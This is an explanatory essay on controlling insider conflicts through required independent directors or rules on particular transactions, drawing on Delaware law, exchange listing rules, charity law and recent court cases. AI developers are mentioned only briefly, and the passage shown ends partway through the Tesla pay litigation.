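# Required independent directors or rules on particular transactions: how to control insider conflicts in companies, charities and AI developers

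## What insider conflicts are and who is supposed to police them

An insider conflict arises when a person with influence over an organisation's decisions stands to gain from a decision that may not serve the organisation. The insider may be a director, an officer (a senior executive), a founder, a controlling owner, or a relative or business of one of these. The simplest form is self-dealing, a transaction, fair or unfair, between the organisation and one of its insiders. Lawyers also call this a related-party transaction. For example, a company might rent its offices from its chief executive, or a charity might buy insurance through a trustee's brokerage.

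Lawmakers have two broad remedies. An independence mandate requires a set share of a board or committee to be independent of the insiders, whatever business comes before it. A transaction-level rule applies only when a conflicted deal comes up, and it sets what the insider must disclose, who must approve the deal, what standard the deal must meet and what happens if it does not. Enriques (2024), in *Related Party Transactions*, similarly classes prohibitions, approval procedures, disclosure, outside advice and court review as tools aimed at deals, and board composition as a structural measure, because it operates whether or not there is an insider deal.

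Both remedies are old in company and charity law. They now also matter for developers of advanced AI, because several proposals would put independent safety overseers over companies whose commercial interests may conflict with other people's safety. This kind of conflict can exist even when no insider is selling anything to the company.

### A board and a bad contract

A board of directors holds final authority over an organisation's business. In Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, the *Directors and Officers* subchapter of the state code says that directors either manage the business or direct the people who do. In practice, executives run the business from day to day, while the board hires and fires them and sets the long-term plans. Directors decide by majority vote at a meeting that a majority of them attend, unless the company's own rules require more. On a board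 of nine, five directors are enough to hold a meeting, and three of those five can approve a decision.

Suppose a nine-member board agrees to pay $1.2 million for services worth $900,000 to a firm that one of its members owns. The organisation loses $300,000 and the director's firm gains it. If the organisation is a company and the director holds 10% of its shares, the director bears $30,000 of the loss but still gains $270,000 overall.

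Economists call this an agency problem, meaning that the people who decide are spending other people's money. Gözlügöl (2022) explains in *Blinded by 'Fairness'* that it takes two forms in listed companies. When thousands of investors each hold a few shares, the danger comes from directors and managers. If a company has a controlling shareholder, an owner with enough votes to choose the board or decide shareholder votes, that owner may profit at the expense of minority shareholders.

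The $1.2 million contract breaches the duty of loyalty, which requires directors to act in good faith for the organisation's best interests and forbids them to use their position for their own. *The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware's official plain-language guide, lists an unfair transaction in which a director has an interest as a standard example of a breach. Directors also owe a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves and pay attention, but courts enforce it far less strictly. If the same nine people had overpaid a stranger by $300,000 through poor bargaining, a Delaware court would generally let the decision stand, provided that most of the directors had no conflicting interest and they had acted in good faith and without gross negligence. This deference is called the business judgement rule. A company's charter may also exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness,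 but not for disloyalty.

### Independent directors and disinterested directors

In discussions of insider conflicts, "independent" and "disinterested" mean different things, although they are near synonyms in everyday speech. Much of the argument over whether to require independent directors or set rules for particular transactions depends on this difference.

Independence is a standing status that a director has or lacks before anyone knows what the next meeting will discuss. The New York Stock Exchange's *Listed Company Manual* (2026) sets a typical test. The board must first find that the director has no material relationship with the company. Certain ties then disqualify a director automatically, such as employment by the company within the past three years, or more than $120,000 in direct pay from it, excluding board fees, during any twelve months of that period. Owning shares, even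 a large number, does not by itself disqualify a director, because the exchange is concerned with independence from management.

Whether a director is disinterested depends on the decision being made. Under the Delaware Code, a director is disinterested if they are not a party to the deal, have no material interest in it and have no material relationship with anyone who does. A director's interest or relationship is material if it could reasonably be expected to impair the director's objectivity.

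Whether a director is independent and whether they are disinterested in a particular contract are separate questions. Suppose the director in the example runs the supplying firm as well as owning it. NYSE disqualifies a director from being independent if their employer has received payments from the company, in any of the last three financial years, above $1 million or 2% of the employer's revenue, whichever is greater. If the supplying firm has revenue of $20 million, the threshold is $1 million and the $1.2 million contract disqualifies the director. If it has revenue of $80 million, the threshold is $1.6 million and the same contract does not automatically disqualify the director, though the board could still judge the relationship material. The director has an obvious stake in the contract in both cases, so is not disinterested. The company's head of engineering, if on the board, cannot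 be independent while employed there, but may have no stake in who wins a catering contract.

Delaware now relies heavily on stock exchanges' general test of director independence when judging particular transactions, so the two remedies are less separate there than they look on paper. According to the law firm Skadden's *New Day, New Rules* (2026), courts used to decide for themselves who was disinterested. Under the Delaware State Senate's *Senate Bill No. 21* (2025), which the governor signed on 25 March 2025, a listed company's director is presumed disinterested in any deal to which that director is not a party, provided the board has found the director independent under the exchange's criteria. If a controlling shareholder is involved, the board must also find the director independent of that shareholder. A challenger can overcome the presumption only with "substantial and particularized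 facts", and nomination by the interested person does not count as evidence on its own. The presumption helps the eight colleagues who vote on the contract much more than the director who owns the supplier.

### Where each remedy acts

An independence mandate governs who sits on the board. If the nine-member board belongs to a company subject to the NYSE majority rule, at least five of the nine must be independent. The director with the supplying firm can stay on the board as one of the other four. The majority rule doesn't forbid the contract or subject it to special scrutiny. Its supporters expect it to work indirectly, because they think five directors without ties to management are more likely to ask what the services are worth.

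A transaction-level rule applies to the individual contract. In Delaware, a director with an interest in a deal can protect it from a lawsuit by getting approval from disinterested directors or disinterested shareholders, or by showing that the terms are fair. The directors' approval counts only if the board knows the material facts about the deal and the director's interest in it, and a majority of the disinterested directors then serving approve the deal in good faith and without gross negligence. On a nine-member board with one interested director, that takes five votes. If five or more of the nine have a stake, the decision must go through a committee of at least two directors who have none.

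None of those eight colleagues has to be independent as the exchange defines it. All of them could be employees of the company, as long as none has a material relationship with the director who owns the supplier. But if the chief executive owns the supplier, the eight employees would be voting on a contract with their own boss, and it would be hard to call any of them disinterested.

### Who can complain

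Somebody has to notice a breach and be entitled to do something about it. Who that is depends on the form of the organisation.

In an ordinary company, the shareholders are supposed to police insider conflicts. They elect the directors, and holders of a majority of the votes can usually remove them with or without cause. If the board will not sue one of its members over the $300,000, a shareholder may be able to bring a derivative action, which is a lawsuit on the company's behalf.

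Charity directors have the same duties, but charities have no owners to enforce them. Most have no voting members either, so the sitting directors choose their successors. *Courts, Constituencies, and the Enforcement of Fiduciary Duties in the Nonprofit Sector* (Mead and Pollack, 2016) lists who can take a charity's director to court: the board itself, the state attorney general and, in some states, members or a few others bringing a derivative action. Donors usually cannot sue, and neither can the people the charity serves, even though the $300,000 could have been spent on them. But a federal appeals court in Washington once let patients sue over a hospital's management because it was "the patients or nobody". In most charities, the attorney general is the only outsider with a clear right to act, and many scholars doubt that attorneys general act often enough.

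A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose named in its charter. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, ordinary company law applies except where the subchapter departs from it, so shareholders can challenge the $1.2 million contract much as they could in any other company. But to sue the board for neglecting the public purpose, shareholders must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. In an unlisted PBC worth $100 billion, they would need $2 billion of stock.

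Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) owe no duty to its intended beneficiaries as such. An informed and disinterested balancing decision stands unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it. Owning the company's stock does not by itself make a director conflicted. Investors in a PBC therefore have roughly the same protection against self-dealing as investors in other companies, but the public named in its charter has less protection than a charity's beneficiaries, for whom an attorney general can go to court.

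### Why not ban insider deals

The law once had a flat ban that would have stopped the $1.2 million contract. Mead and Pollack recount that under the old law of trusts, trustees could not deal with the trust at all, even when the deal was in the trust's best interest. Company directors were originally under the same rule, but courts and legislatures relaxed it for them. Most states now apply the company standard to charities too. Most scholars who have studied the modern rules think they are too lenient, and some want to restore the ban for charities.

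A ban would also block transactions that benefit the organisation. If the director's firm offered the same $0.9 million of services for $0.8 million, because the director cares about the organisation or because the firm already knows its systems, a ban would cost the organisation $100,000. Enriques gives a subtler example, in which a company's laboratory starts to develop a product that the company cannot afford to finish. The controlling shareholder knows the project well and is best placed to develop it, while outside buyers offer less because they cannot tell how likely it is to succeed. If the shareholder pays at least what the project is worth to the company, both sides gain.

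The same case shows why letting the insider buy is risky. The insider is the best buyer because outsiders know little about the project, but that also makes the insider's price hard for them to check. They would have to work out what the project was worth inside the company, and whether any stranger would have paid enough more than the insider to cover the cost of finding and bargaining with that stranger.

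In 2004, a draft paper from the US Senate Finance Committee proposed to restrict charities' dealings with their board members. The head of Independent Sector, a coalition of charities and foundations, warned that small charities in particular often got goods and services from board members at well below market rates. *Nonprofit Governance in the United States* (Ostrower, 2007) includes relevant figures from a 2005 survey of 5,115 charities by the Urban Institute, a research organisation. About 21% had bought or rented something from a board member or an associated company in the previous two years. Of these, 74% reported paying market price, 51% reported paying less, and under 2% reported paying more (a charity with several deals could give more than one answer). The share reporting discounts was highest among the smallest charities, at 58%, and fell to 24% among those spending over $40 million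 a year.

The 2% figure offers little reassurance, because chief executives filled in the questionnaire and few would volunteer that their charity had overpaid a trustee. Among charities that reported no such deals, 75% did not require board members to disclose their interests in firms doing business with the charity, so some of those executives may not have known. Flattering answers probably inflate the 51% figure too, but they are unlikely to account for all of it.

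Ostrower's results give less support to the charity lobby's concerns about a ban on deals with board members. Only 17% of charities that did business with board members thought a ban would make things very difficult. That is under 4% of all charities, and rural charities expected no more trouble than urban ones. Charities would lose some good bargains, but most would manage. A ban is therefore defensible for some organisations, but it is a poor starting point for companies, where the most valuable insider deals may be ones that no outsider could match.

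### The question in its strict form

If insider deals are to remain lawful, someone has to sort the good ones from the bad. Independent directors may well help, and any organisation is free to appoint them. It is harder to decide whether the law must require them or whether rules on particular transactions are enough.

Defenders of the mandate have to point to losses, like the $300,000, that independent directors would have stopped but well-enforced transaction rules would not. Showing that boards with independent directors are better run on average is not enough. Defenders of transaction rules have to say who approves the contract when the supplier is the chief executive and the other eight directors all work for the chief executive. In a company, the shareholders could vote on it or a court could examine the terms, but a charity without members has no shareholders to ask.

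## The case for requiring independent directors

Supporters of independence mandates would prohibit boards on which all the other directors work for the chief executive. They want an independent majority in place before any conflict arises, because a chief executive who wants a bad contract approved has no reason to recruit directors who might reject it. The NYSE gives a similar reason for requiring an independent majority, which it expects to improve oversight and make damaging conflicts less likely.

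### Conflicts that never come up for a vote

The $1.2 million contract is fairly easy to cover with a transaction-level rule, because it has a price, a signature and an insider on the other side. Insiders can also profit without such a contract. A chief executive might fill the senior posts with loyal friends. One who learns through the job that a suitable building is for sale at a low price might buy it personally and never mention it. The organisation is not a party to that purchase, so nobody there gets to vote on it. The duty of loyalty forbids the purchase, but it only helps if somebody finds out. Conflicts over strategy are even harder to control. If a chief executive's bonus rises with revenue, buying a large, unprofitable competitor may be good for the chief executive and bad for the company, even though the sellers have no connection to either.

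*The Political Economy of Board Independence* (Velikonja 2014) treats a generous pay package for a chief executive as a self-dealing transaction, so a transaction-level rule covers it. But pay comes up every year, has no obvious market price and depends on how well the executive has done the job. Supporters of mandates think directors who have watched the executive all year will judge that performance better than people who turn up for one vote.

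An independent majority can act against the insider as well as the deal. It can dismiss a chief executive. It usually cannot dismiss a fellow director, but it can leave that director off the company's list of candidates at the next election, which is nearly as effective. Companies generally put up one candidate for each seat, and in research that Velikonja cites, the median candidate received 97% of the vote, so whoever draws up the list more or less chooses the board. Chief executives used to pick the candidates, and as late as 2001, 28% of companies had no nominating committee.

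Independent directors can also act earlier than a court. A director who questions the $1.2 million price before the board agrees to it saves the organisation $300,000. A court may recover that money years later, less the lawyers' fees, but only if someone sues, which is far from certain when the organisation is a charity. Chuck Grassley, then chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, argued in June 2004 that companies have shareholders watching them, while tax-exempt groups have a board "and that's about it".

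Much academic opinion supports this case up to a point. Velikonja opposes mandates, yet reports general agreement that boards with an independent majority are better than boards full of insiders, and seem more willing to dismiss failing executives, control their pay and reduce self-dealing. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, recommended such majorities for every large public company in 1994. (Whether the evidence on insider dealing bears them out is a separate question.)

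The weak point of independent directors is that they get much of their information from the managers they are supposed to check. In a 2013 survey that Velikonja cites, only about a fifth of large companies made an independent director chiefly responsible for judging whether management's information was timely, accurate and sufficient. This dependence on managers is one reason most of the scholars in her review favour a majority of independent directors but want some insiders to stay. Many companies have gone further, although no law required it. By 2013 the chief executive was the only non-independent director at 60% of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of leading American companies.

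Friendship with management is another difficulty. *Why director independence matters, and how boards can ensure it* (Rockel 2023) quotes the governance scholar Richard Leblanc, who thinks management can win over a board with $10,000 or $20,000 of dinners, clubs and resorts, far below the NYSE's $120,000 limit on direct pay. Being difficult may also hurt a director's career. A study that Velikonja cites found that directors who dismissed a chief executive were less likely to be appointed to another board. A mandate can therefore put people on the board who are free to refuse the chief executive without ensuring that they will.

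### What listed companies must do

The main American mandates followed the accounting frauds at Enron, an energy company, and WorldCom, a telephone company. In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, Congress directed the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, to bar companies from the exchanges unless they had a fully independent audit committee. The NYSE and Nasdaq went further. Since 2004 both have required most of a listed company's directors to be independent and have put independent directors in charge of executive pay and board nominations, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains in *Independence Day*. After the financial crisis of 2008, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also made a fully independent compensation committee a condition of listing, and the SEC issued the rule for it in 2012.

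These committees cover some of the conflicts that rules on particular deals tend to miss. At an NYSE company, the nominating committee selects or recommends candidates for the board. The compensation committee evaluates the chief executive's performance and sets pay based on it, alone or with the other independent directors. It can hire its own consultants and lawyers at the company's expense. The audit committee has at least three members, all of whom must be able to understand accounts, and it oversees the outside auditor and the company's compliance with the law. After its initial public offering, a company has a year to reach an independent majority on its board and complete its committees.

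The tests for independence cover more than jobs, fees and supply contracts. The NYSE also rules out directors with certain ties to the company's auditor. It rules out a director who is an executive of another company if one of the listed company's executives sits on that other company's compensation committee, presumably to stop the two from raising each other's pay. Most of these tests also count the ties of a director's close relatives.

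According to Securities Lawyer 101's *When is a NYSE and NASDAQ Director independent?*, Nasdaq's limit for payments to a supplier is 5% of the recipient's revenue or $200,000, whichever is more. If the director's firm has revenue of $40 million, the NYSE limit is $1 million and the Nasdaq limit is $2 million, so the $1.2 million contract disqualifies the director on the NYSE but not on Nasdaq. With a much smaller supplier, the result can be the reverse. A $300,000 contract with a firm that has revenue of $4 million is over Nasdaq's limit of $200,000 but well under the NYSE's $1 million. A director who passes either test still needs the board to find that the relationship is not material, but the director's own colleagues make that finding.

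### The exemption for controlled companies

Many of these rules do not apply when one person, group or company holds more than half the votes for directors. The NYSE lets such a controlled company operate without an independent majority or independent nominating and compensation committees if it discloses that it is using the exemption. It must still have an independent audit committee. If the holder's share of the votes drops to half or less, the company has a year to comply with the rules it was exempt from.

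This makes some sense, because an owner with most of the votes can already replace bad managers, and one with a lot of money in the company will want to.

The exemption is much harder to defend when the owner is the insider. Suppose the supplier in the example belongs to a shareholder with 60% of both the votes and the shares. The owner bears $180,000 of the $300,000 loss through those shares, but the owner's firm gains $300,000. The owner makes a net gain of $120,000 at the other shareholders' expense. Some founders hold shares with extra votes, so they can control a company while owning little of it. A founder with 60% of the votes and 10% of the shares would make a net gain of $270,000. In either case, six of the nine directors could be the owner's employees if the other three were independent and formed the audit committee. An AI developer whose founders together held most of the votes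 could list its shares on the same terms.

Removing the exemption would have a limited effect, because an owner with 60% of the votes would still elect the independent directors and could replace any who opposed them. The exchange rules therefore mainly protect shareholders from managers, and do little to protect small shareholders from a large one.

### Charity boards in California and New Hampshire

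Charities do not list shares, so the exchange rules do not apply to them, but a few states have their own mandates. The California Legislature's *Corporations Code section 5227* allows no more than 49% of the directors of the state's main type of charitable corporation to be "interested persons". These are people the charity is paying for services rendered in the past 12 months, as employees, contractors "or otherwise", and their close relatives. Reasonable fees for serving as a director do not count. The relatives covered include siblings and various in-laws, but not cousins, nephews or unmarried partners.

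A nine-member board complies with the 49% limit if four of its directors are interested (44%), but not if five are (56%). If five are, a court can order the charity to add directors or remove some. Adding one unpaid director is not enough, because five out of ten is still over 49%, so the charity needs to add two. Removing one of the five and leaving the seat empty is not enough either, because four out of eight is also 50%.

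The director who owns the supplier probably does not count as interested, at least on the literal wording, because the definition covers people whom the charity pays, and here it pays the firm. An owner who trades without a separate company is different, because the charity pays the owner directly. A court might also treat payment to a one-person company as payment to its owner, especially as the definition includes the words "or otherwise". But the definition covers only payment for services, so a director who rents the charity its offices may fall outside it even with no company in between.

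This matters when the board is close to the limit. Suppose four directors are employees or their relatives and a fifth owns the supplier. Five of the nine then have a financial tie to the charity, directly or through family, yet the board complies unless a court counts the fifth. Even if a court counted the owner, the $1.2 million contract would remain valid, because section 5227 expressly leaves transactions valid. A separate section of California law, summarised in Independent Sector's *State laws for charitable organizations*, generally allows such deals if they are fair and reasonable and a disinterested majority of the board approves them beforehand.

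The 49% cap is also based only on financial and family ties. A founder who draws no salary could fill all nine seats with unpaid friends, and none of them would count as an interested person.

The New Hampshire General Court's *Board of Directors of Charitable Nonprofit Corporations* requires a charity's board to have at least five voting members who are not related to one another by blood or marriage, and bars employees from chairing it. Its stated aims are diversity of discussion, connection with the public and public confidence. Private foundations and religious organisations are exempt, and the state's director of charitable trusts can waive the rule for others.

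The New Hampshire rule makes it hard for a family to run a charity as a private business, since at least five voting directors must come from different families. It restricts employees much less. Eight of the nine directors could be unrelated employees, and the supplier's owner could chair the board because the owner is not an employee. California would reject that board because it has eight employees, but would accept a board of three unpaid siblings, which is too small and too closely related for New Hampshire.

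### The Senate's proposals and the voluntary standards

In 2004 the Senate Finance Committee's *Staff Discussion Draft* proposed a stricter national rule. A charity's board would have between three and fifteen members, of whom no more than one could receive pay from the charity "directly or indirectly". That member could not be chair or treasurer. In a public charity (broadly, one that is not a private foundation), at least one member or one-fifth of the board would have to be independent, meaning free of any relationship with the charity or its management that might impair the member's judgement or appear to.

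The word "indirectly" closes much of the gap in California's definition. The supplier's owner would very likely count as the one paid member allowed, so a salaried chief executive would have to leave the board. The test of independence is also broader than California's rule, since a close friendship with the chief executive could appear to impair a director's judgement. But a board of nine would need only two independent directors, since one-fifth of nine is 1.8. The staff relied more on limiting paid members than on requiring independent ones.

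The draft cited voluntary standards to support its limits on paid members. These came from the BBB Wise Giving Alliance, which evaluates charities for donors, and the Evangelical Council for Financial Accountability, which accredits Christian charities. The Standards for Excellence Institute (2004), which commented on the draft, ran another voluntary programme that had started in Maryland and spread to six more states. The Senate staff wanted to give such standards more force without making them compulsory. They proposed $10 million to support accreditation and a requirement that federal agencies favour accredited charities when awarding grants and contracts.

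The charity sector replied through the Panel on the Nonprofit Sector, a group of charity and foundation leaders. According to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Panel on the Nonprofit Sector Releases Draft Recommendations for Senate Finance Committee*, the panel's draft called for boards of at least three directors. One-third of the board would have to be independent before a charity could first qualify as a public charity, and half before that status became permanent. A nine-member board would therefore need three independent directors at first and five later, compared with two under the Senate draft. Congress did not make either proposal a general rule for charities.

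### A cheap and familiar reform

Velikonja thinks Congress chose independence mandates largely because they were easy to pass. They need no public money, sound fair, and resemble institutions that legislators already trust, such as courts and central banks. In her account, large investors and managers accepted them because they headed off more costly laws. Before Sarbanes-Oxley, for example, Congress considered barring audit firms from selling other services to the companies they audited and requiring companies to change auditors regularly. After the 2008 crisis, there were proposals to cap bankers' pay and to separate ordinary banking from investment banking again.

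As evidence that the mandates placed little burden on companies, Velikonja gives the share of S&P 500 companies that already complied when each one was introduced. The table also includes the earlier rules she describes.

| Mandate | Already complying | Earlier rules pushing the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audit committee (Sarbanes-Oxley, 2002) | 97% | NYSE rule since 1978, with a looser definition of independence |
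| Independent majority on the board (exchanges, 2004) | 80% | No general requirement, though Delaware courts deferred to disinterested directors |
| Independent compensation committee (Dodd-Frank, rule issued 2012) | 100% | Tax incentive since 1993; exchange rules on who approves pay since 2004 |

Some of these figures are uncertain. Velikonja's summary of the article, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Independent Directors as a Handy Political Tool*, gives the first as 94%. The 80% may be a mistake, because her data show that independent directors held 80% of S&P 500 board seats in 2004, not that 80% of companies had an independent majority. The true share of companies was probably higher. In a 2003 survey by the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, 90% of its 150 members reported that at least two-thirds of their directors were independent. *Setting the Record Straight* (Clarke 2006)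 cites that survey and also reports that about 75% of all NYSE companies, a broader group, had an independent majority in 2001.

By that last figure, a quarter of NYSE companies still lacked an independent majority on their boards in 2001. Defenders of mandates can argue that a mandate is aimed at the companies that will not change on their own, since an insider who benefits from a friendly board is unlikely to volunteer for a stricter one. A mandate also stops companies that have already reformed from changing back when a new chief executive would prefer it.

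The table also supports the defenders' case. Nearly every large company had an independent audit committee in 2002, after more than two decades of NYSE rules, and all had independent compensation committees in 2012, after years of tax and exchange rules. High compliance in those two cases may show that earlier rules had worked, so it is not evidence that companies would have done the same without rules. The best test is the majority rule, which had no direct predecessor, and a sizeable minority of NYSE companies did not yet comply with it.

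Velikonja's claim that mandates displaced tougher laws is plausible, but she concedes that firm evidence is hard to gather because much of the bargaining happened in private. Congress was also able to combine a board mandate with a tough rule on insider deals in Sarbanes-Oxley, which banned most company loans to executives. And business groups opposed some independence rules. In 2005 the US Chamber of Commerce persuaded a federal court to strike down a rule that would have made mutual fund boards at least 75% independent. Velikonja answers that business groups dislike such rules but dislike direct limits on their conduct even more.

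Her more serious objection is that directors answer to shareholders and often receive much of their pay in shares, so even a director who is wholly independent of management may have little reason to stop a bribe or a price-fixing agreement that makes the company richer at other people's expense. Defenders of mandates can fairly reply that the mandates were meant to prevent harms to the company itself, such as the $1.2 million contract, while Velikonja's examples are harms to outsiders. That reply seems right for self-dealing. It doesn't help much with a safety conflict, where an early product launch might enrich an AI developer's shareholders and endanger everyone else. Directors could be independent of the chief executive and still want the launch to go ahead.

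## The case for relying on rules for particular transactions

Supporters of transaction-level rules think independence mandates regulate the wrong thing. The organisation loses $300,000 because of the $1.2 million contract, and a board full of insiders would lose it no money if none of them did business with it on bad terms. About four in five of the charities in Ostrower's survey said they had bought or rented nothing from a board member in the previous two years. A mandate would make all of them fill seats with independent directors, whereas a transaction-level rule would require very little of them until a deal with an insider came up.

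This freedom matters most to founders and small organisations. Three siblings who start a charity with their own savings may understand its purpose better than anyone they could recruit, and a young company may want its engineers and first investors on the board. Requiring independent directors would make them share control with outsiders who know less about the work, even though they have done nothing wrong.

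Rules on particular transactions also make the person responsible for misconduct pay for it. If a charity breaks California's 49% limit, a court can order it to change its board, but the contract remains valid and the insider keeps the money. A rule on the contract itself can require the insider to return the $300,000 and pay a penalty.

### The five parts of a rule

A transaction-level rule has five parts. The trigger determines which deals the rule covers. The disclosure requirement specifies what the insider or the organisation must reveal, and to whom. The approver is the person or body that must consent to the deal, and the standard is the test its terms must pass. The remedy is what happens if someone breaks the rule.

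A weakness in one part of the rules can make the other parts ineffective. If directors don't have to report an interest in a supplier, even a careful board may approve the $1.2 million contract without knowing about the conflict. If the only remedy is repayment, an insider has little to lose by attempting an improper deal. The rules also don't cover conflicts that involve no insider deal, such as when an AI developer launches a dangerous product early.

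Lawmakers also have to decide whether a deal must both win approval and meet the standard, or whether either is enough. In Delaware either is generally enough, so approval by disinterested people protects a deal even if the price was poor. New Hampshire requires its charities to satisfy both, a difference that matters most when the approvers are honest but careless.

### Disclosure to investors

Item 404 of the SEC's Regulation S-K requires American public companies to report any transaction above $120,000 in which a director, a senior executive, a holder of more than 5% of the shares or a close relative of any of them has a material interest. The company must name the person and give the approximate value of that person's interest. Larger companies must also describe how they review such deals and report any they did not review. These disclosures give shareholders the facts they need to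 complain, sue or sell their shares, though Item 404 does not forbid any deal or require anyone's approval.

Smaller companies face stricter disclosure rules in some respects. They must report two years of deals instead of one, and their threshold is 1% of average total assets if that is less than $120,000. A company with assets of $4 million therefore has to report a $60,000 contract with a director. The SEC proposed dropping both requirements in May 2026, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The company would then no longer have to report the $60,000 contract, but the $1.2 million one would still have to be reported.

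The same proposal would give many more companies the lighter disclosure rules that small ones have in other areas. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Proposes Rules Simplifying Filer Status Determinations and Increasing Disclosure Accommodations* (2026) puts the main dividing line at a public float of $2 billion, counting only the market value of shares that insiders do not hold. Foley & Lardner's *SEC Proposes Reforms to Filer Status Categories and Expanded Disclosure Accommodations* estimates that about 80% of public companies would qualify. Small companies do not have to describe how they review insider deals, so many mid-sized companies would presumably be exempt too. Their investors would still learn about a large contract with an insider, but might not learn who had reviewed it.

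### Fairness review in Delaware

Delaware's courts can award damages for an insider deal or undo it, and how closely they examine the deal depends on who approved it. The strictest standard is "entire fairness" review, in which the defendants normally have to prove that both the process and the price were fair. *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Heightened Protection for Controlling Stockholder Transactions* (Redburn, Ginsburg and Friedmann, 2026) describes entire fairness review as the traditional treatment of deals between a company and its controlling shareholder. To assess the process, judges look at who proposed the deal, who negotiated it and what the approvers knew. To assess the price, they usually hear experts argue about what the asset or service was worth.

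When a court reviews whether a deal was fair, the case often goes to trial, whereas judges can dismiss many business-judgement cases at the outset. Insiders therefore have good reason to want business-judgement review, but for many years a controlling shareholder had no sure way to get it. If a disinterested committee or a majority of the minority shareholders approved the deal, the challenger had to prove that it was unfair, but the court still examined its fairness.

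In 2014, the Delaware Supreme Court gave controlling shareholders a way to avoid stricter review in *Kahn v. M&F Worldwide*, usually known as MFW. The court would apply the business judgement rule if the controlling shareholder made the deal conditional from the start on approval by both an independent committee and a majority of the other shareholders. Each approval makes up for a weakness in the other. A committee can bargain over the price but may be too friendly with the controlling shareholder. The other shareholders are too scattered to bargain, but they can vote down a bad deal that the committee has accepted.

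MFW concerned a buyout, and in 2024 the court confirmed that the same requirements applied to other deals with controlling shareholders, in a case about the separation of Match Group, a dating company, from its controlling shareholder IAC. According to Justia's *Delaware Supreme Court Opinion Summaries*, a committee and the minority shareholders had both approved the deal. The defendants still lost the benefit of MFW because the court required every committee member to be independent of IAC, and one was not.

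A year later, SB 21 loosened these requirements by rewriting section 144 of Delaware's company law. As *Finding Safe Harbor* (2008) explains, the old section only kept a deal from being void because of the conflict alone, so a court could still find that the directors had breached their duties. The new section protects insiders who meet its conditions from damages and from court orders such as injunctions.

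For most deals with a controlling shareholder, either approval is now enough. Earlier case law required both, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*. A deal that takes the company private, usually by buying out the other shareholders, still needs both. Insiders who lack the necessary approval can still defend any deal by showing that it was fair.

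Under the Delaware Code, the committee needs only two directors whom the board considers disinterested, provided it has the power to negotiate and reject the deal. Suppose the supplier in the $1.2 million contract belongs to the shareholder with 60% of the votes. Two of the nine directors could protect that shareholder from a claim for the $300,000 if they were informed and acted in good faith, even if they didn't get a fair price.

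A small group can also decide a shareholder vote. The deal needs a majority of the votes that disinterested shareholders cast. If the holders of half the remaining 40% of the shares vote, the owners of just over 10% of the company can approve the contract.

Supporters of SB 21 say it restored balance and certainty. Pinder (2025), in *Thirty Years Later*, calls the changes "Balancing Amendments" that clarify how disinterested people can approve a conflicted deal. Supporters have a reasonable case, since a subsidiary may buy services from its parent every month, and a shareholder vote each time would be expensive. But the legislature also had a commercial motive. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026) notes that many people saw SB 21 as an effort to keep companies that were thinking of leaving Delaware after unwelcome court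 decisions. Section 144 is supposed to restrain the managers and controlling shareholders who usually lead such a move.

### The Clearway ruling

The constitutional challenge to SB 21 came from Rutledge, a shareholder in the power company Clearway Energy. In April 2024, Clearway bought an asset connected with an Idaho wind project from its majority shareholder. Rutledge sued on the company's behalf, alleging that Clearway had paid too much, according to Bookout, Micheletti and colleagues in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions Providing Safe Harbors*.

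The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Chancery Court of Delaware Granted Certification of Questions of Law* (2025) sets out the undisputed facts, which made the case a good test of the change. A committee of directors whom the board had found independent under NYSE standards had approved the purchase, but the shareholders had not voted on it, so Clearway had one of the two approvals that MFW required. The defendants would have faced a review of fairness under the older law, but the committee's approval might be enough to protect them under SB 21.

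Rutledge sued six weeks after SB 21 became law, arguing that it violated Delaware's constitution by taking remedies away from the Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court, and by applying to deals that insiders had made before it passed. On 27 February 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*.

On the first, the justices reasoned that the Court of Chancery would still hear such claims but judge them by a different standard. Rutledge's broader view would also have threatened other long-settled parts of company law. On the second, Cooley reports that the justices thought it "highly questionable" that Rutledge had lost a vested right, since SB 21 left the right to sue in place. Even if Rutledge had lost one, the law needed only a reasonable link to a legitimate purpose. SB 21 therefore also covers older deals,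 except in cases already pending on 17 February 2025.

The justices held that Delaware's legislature may decide how much protection minority shareholders get. They did not decide whether Clearway overpaid or whether its committee met the new conditions, and they did not have to decide whether one approval protects minority shareholders as well as two.

### Elon Musk's pay at Tesla

The longest test of these rules in recent years concerned Elon Musk's pay as chief executive of Tesla. In January 2018 Tesla awarded him share options in twelve instalments, each earned when the company's market value rose by another $50 billion and it met a target for revenue or profit. The plan was worth up to $55.8 billion, more than 33 times the next largest on record, Musk's own from 2012 (Business Law Today, *Del. Court of Chancery Orders Rescission of Musk’s $55.8B Tesla Compensation Plan*).

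Tesla shareholder Richard Tornetta sued. The parties first disputed whether entire fairness review applied, because Musk held only 21.9% of the shares. In January 2024, Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick of the Court of Chancery ruled that Musk nevertheless controlled Tesla, at least for this deal. Morris James' *Chancery Invalidates Elon Musk’s $55.8 Billion Pay Package* notes that the finding relied on a combination of factors, including the size of his stake.

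The approvals did not satisfy McCormick either. In *Richard J. Tornetta v. Elon Musk et al* (Delaware Court of Chancery, 2024), the judge found that the directors negotiating for Tesla had close ties to Musk. The chair of the compensation committee had known Musk for 15 years, and another member regularly went on holiday with Musk's family. More than 70% of the disinterested shareholders had backed the plan in 2018, according to Stites & Harbison's *Easy Come, Easy Go*, but McCormick held that the vote was not properly informed, because Tesla had told shareholders that its key directors were independent and had left out important facts about how it designed the plan.

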